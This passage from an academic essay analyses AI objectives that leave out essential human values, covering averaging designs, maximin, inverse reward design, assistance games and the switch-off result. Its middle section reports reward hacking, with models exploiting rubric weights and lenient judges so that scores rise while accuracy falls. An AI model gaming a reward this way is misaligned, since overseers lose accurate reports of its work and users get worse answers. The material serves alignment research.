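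The argument depends mostly on the assumption that values multiply, and the evidence for that assumption is limited. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a person who has everything going well except for chronic pain or severe depression may have a level of well-being closer to that of a typical life than to that of the best lives. This is plausible, but a typical life is far from worthless, so the example supports a substantial loss rather than a total one.

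Moorhouse and MacAskill measure shortfalls from the best feasible future, whereas the expected loss here is measured from the present state of the world. They note that religious believers, environmentalists and socialists can each regard the present world as a moral catastrophe by their measure, but that this doesn't make it worse than extinction or the past. A machine could leave the world far short of its potential and still improve it, so their conclusion is weaker evidence that an omitted value is essential than it first appears.

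Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view *fussy* if few likely futures come close to the best on it, and *easygoing* if many do. They find fussiness hard to avoid. On views that add up value without limit, a civilization confined to the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of what is possible. On views that limit value but count goods and bads separately, even a small share of bad things can greatly reduce the total. Only views that set a low limit on the value humanity can add, and combine goods and bads before applying it, are easygoing. Moorhouse and MacAskill find those views implausible.

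These arguments assume that a person's preferences between gambles define how much better one future is than another. On that definition, someone who rejects an easy eutopia must prefer a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the best future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction to many futures that seem wonderful. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that this preference is not intuitively obvious. Someone who would refuse the gamble has some reason to doubt that the missing components matter as much as the theory implies.

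One of their observations bears directly on essential values. Today the main theories of well-being give similar advice, because money, education and health help people whether well-being consists of pleasure, satisfied desires or things like knowledge and friendship. The theories would give different advice to a civilization that could design minds. Present behaviour can make these goods look easy to substitute for one another only because they usually occur together.

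### A hundred omitted values

Suppose an objective leaves out 100 values, and a person thinks each has a 1 per cent chance of being essential. If these chances are independent, the probability that none is essential is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. The probability that at least one is essential is therefore about 63 per cent.

Whether one value is essential is probably not independent of whether another is, because the answers share causes, such as how well people adapt to loss. If people adapt to almost any loss, most of their values are replaceable, but if they adapt badly, many are essential. The table gives a simple model in which there is some chance that human values in general substitute poorly. If they do, each value is essential with a fixed probability, and otherwise none is. In every row, each value has a 1 per cent overall chance of being essential.

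| Chance that values in general substitute poorly | Chance that each value is then essential | Chance that at least one of 100 is essential | Average number essential, if any are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (independent values) | 1% | 63% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 5% | 20% | 5 |
| 5% | 20% | 5% | 20 |
| 1% | 100% | 1% | 100 |

Correlation can also raise the figure above 63 per cent. If a person were sure that exactly one of the 100 omitted values was essential but had no idea which, the chance that the objective leaves out an essential value would be 100 per cent.

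How much correlation matters for the expected loss depends on how the losses combine. If they add up, as in the two-good example, the expected loss from essentiality is the same in every row, because the expected number of essential values is always one. Correlation then affects only whether the harm comes as frequent single losses or as a rare loss of everything. The moderate losses on the substitutable account also add up, so the break-even credence for each value doesn't change. But if losing one essential value makes everything else worthless, as Yudkowsky suggests, losing a second adds no further harm. The third column then gives the expected loss, which falls from 63 per cent of the world's value in the first row to 1 per cent in the last. So people who think that value is fragile have the most reason to care about correlation.

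The number 100 is also arbitrary. Someone who counts friendship, family and romance as three values gets a higher total than someone who counts companionship as one. Splitting a value should lower the credence that each part is essential, because the parts can partly replace one another. With 200 values at 1 per cent each, the chance that at least one is essential, assuming independence, rises to 87 per cent. With 100 values at 0.1 per cent each, it is under 10 per cent. Anyone who uses this calculation has to justify the credence for their particular list.

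### What learned rewards leave out

The calculation suits a designer who writes a list of values, but developers of language models often don't write one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developers then train the language model to score highly on the reward model. They don't have to specify that answers should be relevant, because people's choices already reflect relevance to some extent. The most likely omissions are qualities that raters overlook or that their comparisons never test.

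Rubric-based training, a newer method, returns to using a list, but a longer one. Each question has its own weighted criteria, an AI judge decides which ones an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This makes omissions easier to study, because researchers can compare rubric scores with judgments that don't depend on the rubric.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train models to answer medical and scientific questions. AI judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts, but judges that assessed overall quality preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent. The trained model's answers were more complete but less factually accurate, concise and relevant. Using a more reliable judge during training did not prevent this, because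 the rubric did not sufficiently cover the qualities that declined.

For these judges, the gain in completeness did not make up for the losses elsewhere. This comparison is the closest any of the experiments comes to testing substitutability, but the judges were AI systems. Their preference for the original answer also does not show how much worse the new one was, or rule out that a larger gain in completeness could have been enough.

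*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives a reason why models make such trades. Under a weighted sum, points for easy criteria can make up for missing a critical one, such as a warning about a drug, and the paper found that a model learned to exploit this. Its answers covered more points, but their appropriateness, measured by physicians' criteria that the training did not use, fell below that of the untrained model. In medicine and dialogue, changing only how the criteria were combined, so that groups of them had to hold together, changed whether this collapse occurred. Physicians' criteria do not let minor virtues replace a critical one, so in this case the objective had the wrong elasticity of substitution rather than a missing item.

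*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar failure in a model that answered questions by searching for sources. Its reward included points for correctness, searching often, citing sources and following the format. The model collected the easier points, and its accuracy stopped tracking its reward and never did so again.

### How far the omitted qualities fell

The size of the decline varies a great deal. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with a cheap AI judge and checked them every 20 steps with a stronger one, using questions outside the training set. For the largest model, the stronger judge's score on medical questions peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and averaged 28.2 per cent over steps 400 to 600, while the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5 per cent and fell to about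 46 per cent by step 600.

The science answers also became more alike. Late in training they were mostly repeated headings and lists, and all of them reached the maximum length. Yang and colleagues reduced the damage by leaving out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so the model could not rely on any one criterion. With about half the criteria missing each time, the score fell 16.4 points instead of 21.5. The advantage persisted in the runs they continued for two full passes through the data, but they do not identify a level at which the decline stops.

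In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model lost 0.43 of its accuracy on 320 test questions, while its answers gained more citations, more legal jargon and an average of 86 words. Early in training, accuracy on a smaller test set fell from 0.50 to 0.33 in 30 steps. *MetaRubric* (2026) found a more uneven decline in a medical model, whose answers met fewer of the criteria over time even as its training reward rose. The judge was giving credit for content missing from the answers.

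Not every run ended below where it started. In one of the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the score on HealthBench, a set of health questions with criteria written by physicians, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, so the training still counts as a gain when measured from the starting state. The share of newly credited criteria that the cheap judge should not have credited rose from 39 to 65 per cent and then levelled off.

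The clearest example of levelling off comes from image generation. *MEND* (2026) trained a model on a score that predicts which images people prefer, then measured the diversity of the model's images, which the score did not reward.

| Training updates | Preference score (the reward) | Diversity of the images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.62 | 0.568 |
| 50 | 23.15 | 0.271 |
| 100 | 23.47 | 0.252 |
| 150 | 23.65 | 0.240 |
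| 200 | 23.78 | 0.238 |

Diversity fell by more than half in the first 50 updates and then barely changed, ending at about 42 per cent of its original level. Other measures of image quality improved over the same period. But when the same method trained the model on a score for how attractive an image looks, that score rose from 5.2 to 9.7 and every other measure collapsed. Whether an omitted quality settles, and at what level, therefore depends heavily on which reward the model is trained on.

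*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains why we should not expect a single curve. If a proxy equals the true reward plus a constant, it is wrong about every answer but ranks them all correctly, so optimizing it does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the behaviour that optimization selects. The paper also cites cases of steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), developers can slow the damage by retraining the reward model on new human feedback, though each round helps less than the one before.

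These experiments are better evidence of how far training pushes an omitted quality than of whether that quality is essential. In the two-good example, if y stopped at 42 per cent of its starting level, as diversity did in the image experiment, the system would bring a gain of about 0.24 points if the goods were substitutable and a loss of about 0.84 if y were essential. A person would then expect the system to do harm only if her credence that y is essential were above about 22 per cent. If y instead fell to a floor of 0.01, the system would do harm whether or not y was essential. This comparison questionably treats a diversity score as an amount of a good, and 200 updates of an image model are weak evidence of where a far more capable optimizer would stop.

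## Averaging over possible human values

A designer who cannot tell whether an omitted value is essential can build a system without settling the question. She can list the accounts of human value she finds credible, weight each by her credence in it, and have the system maximize the weighted average of their utility functions. This *averaging design* uses ordinary expected-utility maximization, so its caution comes entirely from the objective.

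Critics doubt that this is enough because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong argues in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* that maximizing expected utility can handle the problem if the utility function includes everything the designers know, including what they know about their own ignorance.

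### A thousand values that may matter

His model has 1,005 variables that start at zero and cannot fall below it. The agent knows that people care about a particular five of them and about 100 of the other 1,000, but it doesn't know which 100. It has a budget of 1,000, and investing m in a variable raises it to √m, so each further unit adds less than the one before. Some of the other 1,000 variables are "stiff", meaning they need 40 times as much investment to reach the same level.

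Armstrong compares three objectives: the mean of the five known variables, the expected mean of all 105 that matter, and the expected minimum of all 105. The table shows the best investments under each objective when 40 candidates are stiff.

| What the agent maximizes | Known variables | Ordinary candidates | Stiff candidates | Expected mean of the 105 | Expected minimum of the 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
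| Mean of the five known | 14.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Expected mean of the 105 | 8.3 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 1.15 | 0.03 |
| Expected minimum of the 105 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The first agent ignores everything its objective leaves out, as any system with an incomplete proxy does. Each candidate has a one-in-ten chance of mattering, so the second agent raises each one to a tenth of the level of a known variable, or to a fortieth of that if the candidate is stiff. Armstrong finds this unsatisfactory because the neglected stiff variables probably include some that people care about.

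The third agent treats all the candidates as equally likely to matter. At most 99 candidates are stiff and 100 matter, so at least one ordinary candidate is sure to matter. The agent therefore sets the known variables and all the ordinary candidates to one level, a, and the stiff ones to a level b that is no higher. If P is the chance that no stiff variable matters, the expected minimum is P·a + (1 − P)·b. With one stiff variable, P is 90 per cent. With 40, it is about 1.4 per cent, so the minimum is almost always b, and any investment that lifts the other variables above b is nearly wasted.

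Armstrong describes a gradual change: the agent mostly neglects the stiff variables while there are few of them and protects them all once there are about 40. That doesn't follow if a stiff variable needs exactly 40 times the investment of another variable to reach the same value. Neglecting a single stiff variable would then save 4 per cent of the budget and raise everything else by about 2 per cent, but with a 10 per cent risk that the minimum is zero, so the agent would protect even one. The gradual change does appear if a stiff variable gives a fortieth of the value for the same investment, and so needs 1,600 times the investment to reach the same value.

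| Stiff variables | Chance that none of them matters | Level of the other variables | Level of the stiff variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 35% | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 12% | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| 40 | 1.4% | 0.12 | 0.12 |

On either reading, the protection comes from the belief about value built into Armstrong's minimum. His third agent is unsure which variables matter but certain that every one that matters is essential, because no gain in the others can raise the minimum. His second agent is equally certain that the variables are perfect substitutes. Neither is uncertain whether values are essential. An agent that gave 99 per cent credence to the mean and 1 per cent to the minimum would raise the stiff variables in the first table only from 0.021 to 0.026. On this scale, the essential account never implies a large loss, because the minimum cannot fall below zero.

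Armstrong thinks the strict minimum isn't necessary and a softer version, which gives most weight to the lowest variables, would allow less conservative trade-offs. He also concedes that his agent starts with a list of 1,000 candidate variables, whereas real designers would have to compile one and might not know whether people want a given variable to be high or low.

### Backing the likelier account

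Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, uses a simpler example to ask when an averaging system should ignore an account. A robot can move one square left or right each turn, or stay where it is. Under one account of its reward, it earns a point for every turn on the left square. Under the other, it earns a point for every turn on the right square. The robot assigns these accounts probabilities of 50.1 and 49.9 per cent respectively, and it cannot learn more about which is correct.

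The robot's best policy is to go left and stay there forever, even though this seems to ignore the second account because of a tiny difference in probability. Staying on the left earns an expected 0.501 points a turn. Moving back and forth earns only 0.25, because the robot spends half its time on the empty square in the middle. Moving rarely could not beat 0.501 either.

Armstrong adds that a supporter of the second account would have agreed to this policy in advance. Before she knew which account would be slightly more likely, she would have expected half a point per turn from a robot that backs the more likely account and a quarter from one that alternates. He therefore attributes the fear of such behaviour to something people know about their values that the example leaves out.

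To model diminishing returns, Armstrong changes the rewards so that after n turns on a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(log n + 1) points instead of 1. If the robot discounts the future and gives each account of the rewards a nonzero probability, its best policy is now to visit both squares infinitely often.

A robot that visits a square infinitely often can still neglect it for a very long time. If the robot gives the left account 90 per cent credence, the left square stays more attractive for about 3,000 turns, ignoring discounting and the turn lost in crossing. At 99 per cent, the figure is about 10^42 turns. When returns diminish this slowly, an account with 1 per cent credence has almost no influence on the robot's behaviour, just as a gently essential value contributed little to the expected loss in the two-good example.

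The robot's choice also depends on whether an option can serve both accounts. Armstrong adds a square that gives 0.7 points on the left account and 0.5 on the right. The robot expects about 0.60 points a turn there, so it prefers that square to the left one, and both accounts gain points. If a square instead gives 1.5 points on the left account and −0.1 on the right, the robot expects 0.70 and goes there, although the right account ends up with fewer points than if the robot had stayed at home.

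Armstrong concludes that people need not fear an averaging system unduly if four conditions hold:

1. The system averages over the accounts instead of picking the likeliest.
2. The ideal account is on its list and does not get an unfairly low probability.
3. The accounts share a normalized scale, so that those that are easy to score highly on do not attract all the effort.
4. If the ideal account has diminishing returns, the system's version of it has them too.

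He thinks the second is the hardest to meet. Learning methods usually favour simple explanations, and a full account of what people value is likely to be complicated, so a learner will tend to give it less credence than a simpler proxy.

### When a low weight protects a value

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, had earlier disputed Armstrong's optimism. One of his objections is that giving an account of human values a small weight in an average does not guarantee it any share of the world. The weight only sets the rate at which the system trades that account against others. For example, a system with even odds between a goal of making paperclips and a goal of making staples has no reason to make some of each, and will make whichever takes fewer resources.

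Suppose each account's utility runs from 0 to 1 and the true account has weight w. An outcome with utility 0 on the true account can still average 1 − w if it has utility 1 on every other account, while the best outcome on the true account might average only w. So only a weight above one half guarantees that the system will not choose an outcome with utility 0 on the true account. Demski grants that real cases should be better than this, because credible accounts are all meant to explain the same human behaviour and will agree about a lot.

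Armstrong replied in the comments that the one-half figure holds only if the true utility is roughly linear in resources. If losses are steep when some key variable runs out, even an account of human values that is given little weight will limit how far the system goes.

A variant of the two-good example can test this exchange. Each unit of y that the system gives up still yields two units of x, and x is worth 2(√x − 1) whether or not y matters. Under one hypothesis y is worthless, and under the other it matters. For three ways y could matter, the table shows the level at which an averaging system stops giving up y, when y starts at 1 and cannot fall below 0.0001.

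| Credence that y matters | If y is worth 50 points a unit | If y is worth log y | If y is worth 1 − 1/y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.03 |

In the linear column, a unit of y is worth 50 times as much as a unit of x is at the start, yet at a credence of 1 per cent the system still destroys nearly all of y. In the last column, a unit of y starts out worth no more than a unit of x, but the same credence stops the system at 0.09. If y turns out to matter there, the system loses about 9 points, whereas a system whose proxy left y out would lose nearly 10,000. Armstrong's reply is therefore correct for steep accounts and Demski's objection for linear ones.

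The protection also depends on the common scale. Armstrong's third condition requires this scale to be normalized, and the simplest way to do that is to give the two accounts equal ranges. In the last column, this divides the weight on y by almost 7,000, because losing y makes the range of the account that includes it so wide. At a credence of 1 per cent, the system then stops at about 0.001, and the loss if y matters rises to about 880 points. Normalizing in this way therefore undoes most of what the fourth condition achieves.

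Demski was reluctant to base the argument on assumptions about how utility depends on resources. He mentioned a different rule, under which the system combines the accounts' utilities into a weighted product, as Nash bargaining does with gains. No benefit to the other accounts would then justify driving one to zero. The rule gives the same ranking as a weighted average of the utilities' logarithms, so it treats every account as if its losses became steep near zero, even an account that someone holds to be linear. It also needs a zero point for each account.

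### Accounts that are not on the list

Demski's other objections concern the list itself. Bayesian learning, in which a system updates its credences as evidence comes in, usually has good guarantees only if one of the hypotheses is true. A system that is a small part of the world cannot represent everything in it, so its list may not include a complete account of human values. Its credences might then never settle, swinging back and forth as evidence arrives that fits none of the candidates.

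Suppose that, in Armstrong's model, people also care about a 1,006th variable that nobody put on the list. An agent that maximizes the expected minimum leaves that variable at zero, so the true minimum is zero, however evenly the agent treats the others. If the mean were the right measure of value, the same omission would reduce value very little. A complete list therefore matters most to people who think that values are essential.

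Armstrong defines the desired utility function as the result of some process for working out a person's preferences. This puts the right function among the possibilities by definition, though the set has to be enormous. A commenter on Demski's essay suggested that the true account of human values need not be on the list if, for every plan it would rule out, some account on the list would rule out that plan too. That seems more achievable, but in an averaging system an account can rule out a plan only if the loss it implies is large enough to make up for its low weight.

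Demski also argues more generally that an average of several proxies is itself a proxy, roughly right but failing under strong optimization. It may withstand more optimization than a single proxy before it fails, but he sees no reason why it should withstand unlimited optimization. He expects the accounts to agree about familiar plans, on which people have given feedback, and to disagree about unfamiliar ones. A powerful search will look among the unfamiliar plans, since there are far more of them, and may find some that most accounts rate extremely highly and one rates as a disaster.

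An averaging system with fixed weights maximizes one fixed utility function, so Demski is right that averaging gives it no special immunity. But the theorem about ruinous proxies concerns functions that leave out a value, so it does not apply to an average that includes every value with roughly the right steepness at low levels. The argument is stronger against averages whose candidates are all wrong in the same unfamiliar situations.

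Marklund and colleagues give a related reason not to rely on averaging alone. They bound the information that a safe objective needs, and they prove the bound first for what they call a coherent reward function. Such a function equals the expected true reward given the information in the function itself. A system that averaged perfectly over everything its designer had left unclear would have a coherent reward function, so the bound applies to it too.

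Marklund and colleagues' proof assumes that the range of outcomes an agent can bring about contains no evidence about which of them are good. That is doubtful, because people have arranged much of the present world to suit themselves, and an agent could learn from this. The objective in their model is also fixed before the agent learns anything about its surroundings. They suggest relaxing this by letting the designer give feedback as she watches the agent work and letting the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of.

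### Learning while acting

The left-or-right robot cannot learn which account is true. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented on the example that this matters a great deal, because a system that can gather information about the true reward will almost always do worse if it instead settles on the most likely reward, or on the average, and optimizes that. Armstrong agreed. A robot that could ask would use a few turns to find out whether left or right was correct, and would then earn nearly a full point a turn instead of half.

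Some of Demski's commenters thought this answered him, since a plan that is bad on one credible account is the kind of plan worth asking about. Demski replied that asking has diminishing returns. A system will not spend a galaxy's resources on learning ever finer details of human preference, and some accounts may differ only in ways that no available evidence can reveal. Once further questions are no longer worth the resources, the system will optimize whatever mixture of accounts remains. This is a difficulty for essential values because evidence about the last 1 per cent of a plentiful good is so scarce.

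Researchers study systems that learn in this way as *assistance games*, in which a person and a machine share one reward but only the person knows what it is. The largest so far is in *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), where an assistant helps someone build a house in a version of Minecraft without seeing the plan. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, whereas earlier studies had at most about twenty goals. The assistant's neural network predicts the person's next action and the probability of each type of block at every location. The assistant plans by simulating sequences of moves based on these predictions.

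The assistant built about 26 per cent of the house when paired with a simulated human, and cut that partner's actions from 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for the human expert. When a player broke a misplaced block, the assistant often removed others like it. Laidlaw and colleagues contrast this approach with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards single responses and so gives a model little reason to ask questions or hedge.

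These results show that a system can be useful while considering a vast number of possible goals. They provide little evidence about essential values, because a player gains a point for each correct block, loses only one for each wrong block, and can always break a wrong block and try again. The true plan is also always among the possibilities.

Uncertainty does not guarantee that a person can correct the machine either. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a robot that must help complete one of two four-block shapes. Two blocks are already stacked. A person who wants the first shape has one good move, adding a block at the side. A person who wants the second, an L, can add a block at the side or on top.

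The robot assumes that people simply make the next useful move, so it considers a side block twice as likely if the person wants the first shape. If its initial credence in the first shape is b, its new credence is 2b/(1 + b). An initial credence of 30 per cent rises only to 46 per cent, so the robot still completes the L. Adding a block on top would only confirm the L. If the robot begins with more than two-thirds credence in the wrong shape, the person cannot stop it from building that shape.

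Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve the problem by having the robot treat the person's moves as deliberate signals. Someone who wanted the L could have made that clear by building upwards, so the robot infers that a block at the side means the other shape. They prove that one round of this reasoning is enough, whatever the robot believed at the start, in a class of games where each goal can be matched with its own distinct action. Other researchers worry that such a robot will make mistakes with people who are not trying to signal anything. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot still responds more to what people do, which gives people more control.

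Steep losses would help here, as they did with y. The robot needs a credence of one half to build the first shape only because the two possible mistakes are equally bad. If wrongly building the L were ten times as bad as the opposite mistake, a credence of 1 in 11 would be enough, and a block at the side would correct any robot that started with a credence of more than about 5 per cent in the first shape. But the robot would have to know about the difference in stakes.

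*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a version that the two players repeat many times, with preferences that can change between rounds. The assistant never sees the preferences, but it observes the pair's reward after each round. Learning from results works for mistakes that people can recover from, but a system that learned y was essential by destroying it would learn this too late to prevent the loss.

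### Other uses of the uncertainty

A system can represent uncertainty about values without averaging utilities. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, starts from proofs in ethics that several plausible principles contradict one another. Suppose three principles imply that A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. No consistent ranking satisfies all three, but a system can divide its credence equally among the three rankings that each violate one principle. Each principle then holds with probability two-thirds. Eckersley proves that with n principles in such a cycle, at least one must be violated with probability at least 1/n, so no division of credence can give all three principles a probability above two-thirds.

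He conjectures that powerful systems with uncertain objectives will not try to disempower others unless those others threaten a wide range of goals. He also recommends that high-stakes systems record how likely each outcome is to be better than another, and that they ask for supervision when no action is clearly the most likely to be best. These records leave out how much better one outcome is than another. If a system gives 1 per cent credence to running destroying an essential value and 99 per cent to a slight gain, running is very likely the better action, so the system goes ahead without asking for supervision.

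A more recent approach, from Singha's *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), gives an action's reward less weight when several trained estimators disagree about the action's value or several raters disagree about its reward. In small grid worlds, this reduced cases of reward hacking, in which a system scores well while failing at the real task, by up to 93.6 per cent compared with standard methods. The raters were simulated, and the tests were far simpler than any setting in which an essential value might be at stake.

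The method assumes that the reward is most likely to be wrong where the estimators and raters disagree most. This is reasonable when an instruction is ambiguous or a situation is unfamiliar. But if every rater overlooks the same value and every estimator learns from those ratings, the raters and estimators will agree, and the system will pursue the reward without added caution.

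## Maximin and other robust designs

An averaging system needs a credence for every account of human value, and few people could defend giving an account 1 per cent rather than 5. Robust designs rely less on credences or don't use them at all. They start from a list of accounts and look for an option with an acceptable outcome whichever account is true.

*Maximin* chooses the option whose worst outcome over all the listed accounts is best. *Minimax regret* chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, where an option's regret on an account is how far it falls short of the best available option, as that account measures it. *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* (2023), an econometrics paper, credits minimax regret to Savage in 1951. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) states that if the chosen policy's largest regret is δ, no other policy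 can beat it by more than δ, whichever listed reward function is true.

### Four designs in the two-good example

The table compares four designs on the original path, where the system gains two units of x for each unit of y it gives up. As before, the two accounts are matched at the starting world.

| Design | Level of y at which it stops | Change in utility if substitutable | Change in utility if essential |
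|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy that mentions only x | 0.01 | −0.35 | −98.3 |
| Averaging, with 1% credence in essentiality | 0.52 | +0.24 | −0.45 |
| Minimax regret | 0.75 | +0.18 | about 0 |
| Maximin | 0.88 | +0.10 | +0.06 |

The gap between the proxy and the other designs is much larger than the differences among those designs. Maximin loses about 0.14 points more than averaging if the goods are substitutable, and about half a point less if y is essential. A person whose credence in essentiality is really 1 per cent does best with averaging. If she set the system to 1 per cent but should have set it above about 12 per cent, minimax regret would have served her better, or maximin if she should have set it above about 57 per cent.

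All the designs except the proxy depend on at least one account on the list including y. If every account includes only x, these designs all push y down to 0.01, just as the proxy does.

In this example, each robust design stops where some averaging system would. Minimax regret stops where an averaging system using a credence in essentiality of about 34 per cent would, and maximin stops where one using 100 per cent would. So a designer who adopts maximin to avoid choosing a credence gets a system that behaves as if she had chosen 100 per cent.

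One oddity of minimax regret is that an option it rejects can still change which option it selects. Suppose the system could also take a gamble worth 1 point if the goods are substitutable and −98 if y is essential. Minimax regret rejects the gamble, but having it available raises the regret of every other option if the goods are substitutable. If the design has to pick a single option, it now stops at 0.5 instead of 0.75.

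The best policy may also involve chance, as *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* points out before restricting itself to policies that don't randomize. In the version where each unit of y yields eight units of x, suppose the only choice is whether to run the system all the way to the floor. Refusing has a regret of about 2.17 points if y is substitutable, and running has a regret of about 98 if y is essential. A system allowed to randomize would run with a probability of about 2.2 per cent. That lowers the largest regret only to 2.13, which doesn't seem worth a 1 in 46 chance of destroying y.

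### What a worst-case design needs

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes deriving the list of accounts from the proxy itself. In its example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, but forgets that lava exists. The robot treats her reward as evidence about what she wants, given the places she had in mind when she wrote it. Her training maps had no lava, so a reward that punishes lava would have led to the same behaviour on them as one that ignores it. The robot therefore regards both as likely, draws a sample of such rewards, and plans for the worst of them.

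In simple grid worlds, the robot reliably avoided the lava. In a harder version, it had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. It still reliably avoided the lava if Alice's reward was fitted directly to those numbers. The method worked less well when a classifier first sorted each square into grass, dirt or target. The robot then had to infer what Alice wanted from behaviour planned on the sorted terrain, which is harder than working from the raw numbers.

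Averaging would not have helped this robot much. Rewards in the model are linear, so averaging over them is the same as using the mean reward, which is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the worst case instead. If lava is equally likely to be good or bad, its average value is zero and a robot that averages walks straight in. Averaging protected y in the earlier examples because the losses were steep, but a linear reward has no such steep losses.

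The drawback is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including "a giant pot of gold". The method also fails if none of the candidate rewards is close to the true one. For example, if the robot saw the terrain only as colour values, probably no linear reward would describe what Alice wants.

A worst-case design also needs a baseline for each account, because the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary but can change which account looks worst. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that shifting the zero point of the features could make their robot choose a particular action almost regardless of its merits. They conclude that "rewards need a reference point."

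In the two-good example, maximin's result depends heavily on the baseline. Maximin stops at 0.88 when the starting world scores zero on both accounts. Suppose a designer instead assigns zero to each account's worst feasible outcome. Almost every outcome then scores about 98 on the essential account, so the substitutable score is lower except very close to the floor. Maximin therefore maximizes utility on the substitutable account and stops at 0.5, where the loss on the essential account is half a point.

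Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three baselines. They set all candidate rewards equal at the robot's initial state, set them equal for typical behaviour in training, or measured each plan against the other available plans. Typical training behaviour worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. They expect the best baseline to depend on the situation. This comparison uses the state before optimization, which has the advantage that the system does nothing if no option is better than that state on every account.

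Minimax regret needs no baseline, since it compares options only within one account, but it needs a common unit. If the accounts have equal ranges instead of equal marginal utilities at the start, it stops at 0.55 instead of 0.75. Maximin needs a baseline but depends less on the units. With the starting world as the baseline, it stops between 0.75 and 0.88 whatever the units are. This robustness to units is an advantage for a designer who doubts that losses on rival accounts can be compared.

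Finally, the system must be able to observe the omitted value. The robot in *Inverse Reward Design* had no name for lava but could avoid it because it looked different to the robot's sensors. If lava had looked exactly like dirt, the worst-case reward would have been the same for both kinds of square. Likewise, a content recommender designed to protect community well-being needs some signal that changes when well-being falls, and its designers found well-being the hardest attribute to measure.

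### When the machine is the worst case

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply maximin differently. In their model, people know what they value but can't predict how the machine will pursue the proxy. At regular intervals, a person sees the state of the world and either gives the machine a new proxy or switches it off. She wants the strategy that gives the best outcome if the machine behaves in the most harmful way that still raises its proxy score.

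Their Proposition 3 states that she should switch the machine off at once. Whatever proxy she gives it, the machine might raise an attribute in the proxy by a tiny amount ε per unit of time while lowering an omitted one by 1/ε. The proxy score then rises, but for small enough ε her utility falls however briefly the machine runs, whereas switching it off leaves her utility unchanged.

That result is hardly useful as advice, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call it "unsatisfying and unsurprising". But it does show that maximin is workable in the table above because the designer knows the system can gain two units of x for every unit of y it gives up. With no assumption about the exchange rate, the safest level of y would be 1.

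Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose three solutions. All three assume that the resource constraint is convex and that utility is concave, meaning that each extra unit of a good adds no more value than the last.

Proposition 2 concerns a machine that holds every omitted attribute at its starting level. If, at those levels, the proxy assigns the mentioned attributes the same value as true utility does, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. The proof takes one line, but building such a machine is hard because it would have to avoid changing many things that nobody has listed. Existing methods approximate this by penalizing changes to the world in general. Holding the omitted attributes fixed can also prevent any gain. In the two-good example, all the extra x comes from giving up y, so a machine that kept y at 1 would do nothing.

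Updating the proxy often is a second remedy, provided that the machine wastes nothing. By Theorem 3, a well-chosen proxy improves the world while the world stays close to its starting state. Proposition 4 extends this to a series of updates. Every step is an improvement if the machine moves slowly enough that the world stays inside this safe neighbourhood until the next update, and the person then chooses a new proxy from the attributes that matter most to her at that point. The guarantee does not hold when the most sensitive attributes she could include are exactly as sensitive as the next one.

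With only x and y, and room for one attribute in the proxy, that happens where a perfect objective would stop, at 0.5 if the goods are substitutable and 0.88 if y is essential. If y is essential and the machine lowers it by at most 0.05 between checks, the person can overshoot by at most 0.05, which loses less than a hundredth of a point.

For this to work, she needs only an accurate sense of what she would trade now, not a theory of her own values. At the start, a unit of y is worth one unit of x to her whether y is essential or substitutable. When y has fallen to 0.88, she would want two units of x to give up another unit of y if y is essential, but only about 1.2 if the goods are substitutable. The two cases can therefore be told apart while y is still plentiful. Even if y substitutes easily at first and becomes essential only near some subsistence level, as Drupp's model of nature's services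 allows, frequent checks would reveal the change as it happened.

This is an improvement over averaging and maximin, which have to settle the trade-off in advance. It depends, though, on several conditions that are easy to assume in a model. The person must notice the fall in y and judge its importance correctly at the time, but a loss of community trust or of species may become apparent only years later. The machine must also be slow compared with her, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that it must not interfere with her ability to change the proxy.

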